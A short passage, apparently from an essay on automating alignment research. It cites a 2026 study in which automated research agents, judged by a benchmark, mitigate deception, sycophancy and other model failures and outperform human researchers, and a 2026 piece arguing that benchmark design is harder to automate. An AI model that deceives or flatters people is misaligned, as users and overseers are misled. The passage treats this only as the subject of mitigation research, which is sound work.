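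Another response is to automate only what a benchmark can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, defend their agents' work on deception, sycophancy and other failures on the grounds that they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible human reviewer, to judge whether a fix worked. Their agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But people still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual research and expects it to be harder to automate than running experiments because it lacks a checkable signal of progress.
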